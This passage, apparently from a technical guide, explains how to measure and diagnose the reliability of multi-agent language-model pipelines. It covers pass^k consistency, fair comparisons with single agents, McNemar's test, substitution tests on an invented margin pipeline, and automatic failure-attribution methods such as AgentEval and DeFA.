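| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on a single attempt, and by 30 points when a task counts only if all 20 attempts succeed. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed on all 20 attempts for about 0.03% of them. It did so for almost half, so all its failures were on the remaining tasks. Qwen succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 78% of the tasks.

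Wan and colleagues ran each of 19 models five times and found a similar pattern. The models' scores for succeeding at least once fell within a seven-point range, about the size of the random variation, while their scores for succeeding all five times spanned 44 points.

An agent can be unreliable because it fails consistently, not because it is erratic. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents make the right decisions in multi-stage analyses. In one group of tasks, where the agent should depart from the planned route, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts. The same failures recurred on each attempt.

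*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents that operate a desktop computer are inconsistent. One system based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only 36% every time. Removing the randomness from text generation raised pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs, for two small models but lowered it for a third, from 22% to 17%. Clearer instructions helped more, raising pass^3 from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used the grading scripts to write these instructions, so some of the gain came from telling the agent what the scripts checked.

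They also made cosmetic changes to the desktop, which lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats robustness to such changes as separate from consistency under identical conditions, which is all that pass^k measures. A test set for the margin pipeline should therefore include a few rewordings of each request and reports in several layouts.

### A fair comparison with simpler systems

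When Shu and colleagues gave one agent all the specialists' tools, it succeeded in 60% of travel scenarios, 80% of mortgage scenarios and 53% of software scenarios. The multi-agent system succeeded in 90% of the scenarios in each domain, but its users waited two to three times as long per turn, and the single agent didn't get that extra time to try again or check its work. The researchers also wrote the assertions for the multi-agent system, then replaced the specialists' names with the single agent's.

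Suppose the pipeline costs six cents per request and a single agent costs two. To compare them at equal cost, the developer can run the agent three times and use the most common answer. The developer shouldn't use the best of the three, because picking it requires the answer key. The developer can also run the agent once with a larger reasoning budget. If the pipeline is compared with a single model call, the prompt should include the documents if they fit, since otherwise the test only shows that the model can't search.

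Which setup does best can depend on the measure. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 engineering simulations, with five runs per task. With all six models, a simple agent had a higher pass@3 than a single call, but it had a higher pass^3 with only four. The simple agent also cost less than OpenHands, a more elaborate agent, with every model, and had a higher pass@3 with five of them. Yet the best pass^3 in the study, 78.8%, came from Claude Opus 5 with OpenHands.

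Both systems should answer the same requests, so that the developer can compare them one by one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks on which two systems have the same result. If b tasks are reliable only with the new system and c only with the old one, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c).

If only the pipeline is reliable on 15 requests and only the single agent is reliable on five, the result is (15 − 5)²/(15 + 5) = 100/20 = 5. When two systems are equally good, values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time.

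### Replacing one stage's output

Scores for separate stages show where mistakes occur but not how much each mistake affects the final result. Multiplying the scores together can also give a poor estimate of the whole pipeline's success rate. In Wan and colleagues' benchmark, models passed 93% of single subtasks, and their success rate on chains of 20 was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the subtasks' rates. One likely reason is that the subtasks were only loosely connected, so agents could skip some of the earlier work. Successful runs typically needed only 14 calls.

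A substitution test measures the effect of a stage directly. The developer replaces its output with a correct one, reruns everything after it, and counts the additional right answers. Suppose the margin pipeline answers 70 of 100 compound requests correctly, and the 30 failures have these invented causes:

| What went wrong | Requests |
|---|---|
| The search returned the wrong report for B | 6 |
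| The search was right, but the worker misread B's figures | 8 |
| The worker misread A's figures | 5 |
| The workers misread both companies' figures | 7 |
| All figures were right, but the final answer was wrong | 4 |

The developer doesn't know these causes yet and runs four substitutions.

| Correct output supplied | Right answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| B's report | 76 | 6 |
| B's figures | 84 | 14 |
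| A's figures | 75 | 5 |
| Both companies' figures | 96 | 26 |

The gains can't be added together, for two reasons. First, supplying B's correct figures also repairs the six failed searches, because the later steps no longer depend on the report. Adding the gains for B's report and B's figures would count those six requests twice. Second, when both A's and B's figures are wrong, correcting only one set doesn't help. Supplying both sets therefore gains 26, more than the 19 from adding the separate gains of 5 and 14.

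The 14-point gain also overstates how much a better extraction model could help B. Even a perfect one would read the wrong report in six cases, so it would add only 14 − 6 = 8 points. The final-answer stage needs a different test, because replacing its output with the correct one would make every answer right. Its errors are the four that remain when all its inputs are correct.

Chance can distort the test. If the developer reruns only the 30 failures, and each has a 20% chance of succeeding on a second attempt, about six will succeed without any repair. The developer can correct for this by running all 100 requests several times with the substitution and the same number of times without it.

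### Tracing faults automatically

Writing correct outputs for every stage takes time, so researchers have tried to find the faulty step from the log alone. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) turns each run into a graph in which every step points to the steps that use its output. GPT-4o scores each step from 1 to 5, mostly in relation to the input it received. If a step scores below a threshold, the program checks whether any of the steps that supplied its input also failed. If so, it attributes the failure to the one with the lowest score. Otherwise, it labels the step itself a root cause.

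In the run where B's worker misreads operating income, the calculation uses its input correctly and should get a high score, as should the final comparison. Only the extraction fails, so the failure is attributed to it, provided that the judge can compare the figure with the report. If the search had also failed, the failure would be attributed to the search instead.

In April 2026, Guo and colleagues reported results for 150 runs of three company workflows, with agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B. The method found 72% of the root causes that experts had identified, compared with 38% for the same judge without the graph. Two experts agreed 81% of the time. Of the wrong attributions, 72% were one step away from the true cause, so about 92% of all attributions were right or one step off. Accuracy fell to between 52% and 61% on logs from two public benchmarks.

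The researchers also replaced the blamed step's output with a correct one in 30 failed runs, and the judge's scores for later steps rose in 26 of them. This supports the method less than it seems to, because a correct output can repair later steps even if the original fault was in an earlier step, as with B's figures and B's report.

In a four-month trial, engineers on three teams received 23 warnings that a change had made a workflow worse. They judged eight of these genuine, 12 borderline and three false. The median time to find a cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, but the first figure comes from a survey and the second from system logs.

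Less orderly systems are harder to diagnose. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

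*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reports the best results so far. Its system divides a long log into segments, links each step to the earlier ones whose content it uses, and lists suspicious steps. It then traces how each suspicious step affected later ones, and a final model call chooses the one that caused the failure. In one run, one agent retrieved a table of popular films, and a second agent overlooked one and counted five instead of six. The system correctly identified the second agent's reading of the table as the error, rather than the search or the final answer.

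| Results on Who&When | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% | – |
| Whole log in one prompt, GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA's advantage is mainly in precision. Giving the same model the whole log located the error to within three steps almost as often, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro this simpler method did slightly better, at 72.8% against 69.0%. An engineer who reads the surrounding steps anyway may not need DeFA, but a program that repairs the faulty step automatically would.

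DeFA did better on 300 text logs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, where it found the correct step in 80.3% of logs and the correct agent in 85.4%. The simple method found the correct step in 69.7% of the same logs. Researchers made those failures by inserting known errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. On the longest logs in the original collection, which have 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. The margin pipeline has eight steps and records each stage's output, so it should be among the easier systems to diagnose.

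### When several faults are enough

All these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that each failure has one right explanation. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, provided the later steps are then done correctly. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

On the seven requests where both companies' figures were wrong, this definition assigns the fault to whichever worker ran first. If A's worker ran first, correcting its mistake counts as a repair because the definition assumes that B's worker then also gets its figure right. Correcting only B's mistake leaves A's in place. When the workers run in parallel, the result depends on which happened to finish first. In a substitution test, by contrast, correcting either mistake alone would not change the outcome.

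*DCFA* (2026) proposes another rule for failures that no single correction can repair, which is to blame the error whose correction reduces the failure most. In this example, correcting either error alone makes no difference to a pass-or-fail score. If each correct margin change earns one point, the two corrections reduce the failure equally. Neither rule gives a good reason to blame one worker rather than the other.

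In the opposite case, which is common in pipelines with checks, repairing either of two stages would have prevented the failure. Suppose B's worker misreads a figure and a faulty source check lets it through. The earliest-error rule assigns the failure to the worker, but the developer may find the check easier to fix, and a working check would also catch other misread figures.

A pipeline can cause harm through a combination of steps that are each reasonable, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "diffuse causation". The mix-up between percentage points and a relative increase would be an example if the sub-questions had specified only "the change in margin", since either unit would then be a reasonable choice.

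Experts also disagree about where runs go wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone had marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one specialist. Some of this disagreement must come from different standards, since the specialists received no guidance on what counted as a correct strategy. But the disagreement does mean that an automatic method can contradict a benchmark's label and still give a reasonable explanation.

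A developer should rule out a faulty grader, an outdated test file or a broken tool before blaming any stage, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises. It also recommends recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits several explanations. For the other failures, the most useful record is the smallest set of corrections that makes the answer right. In the invented test, 23 of the failures need one correction, and the seven in which both companies' figures were wrong need two. A developer can then tell in advance that improving only the reading of B's reports won't fix those seven.
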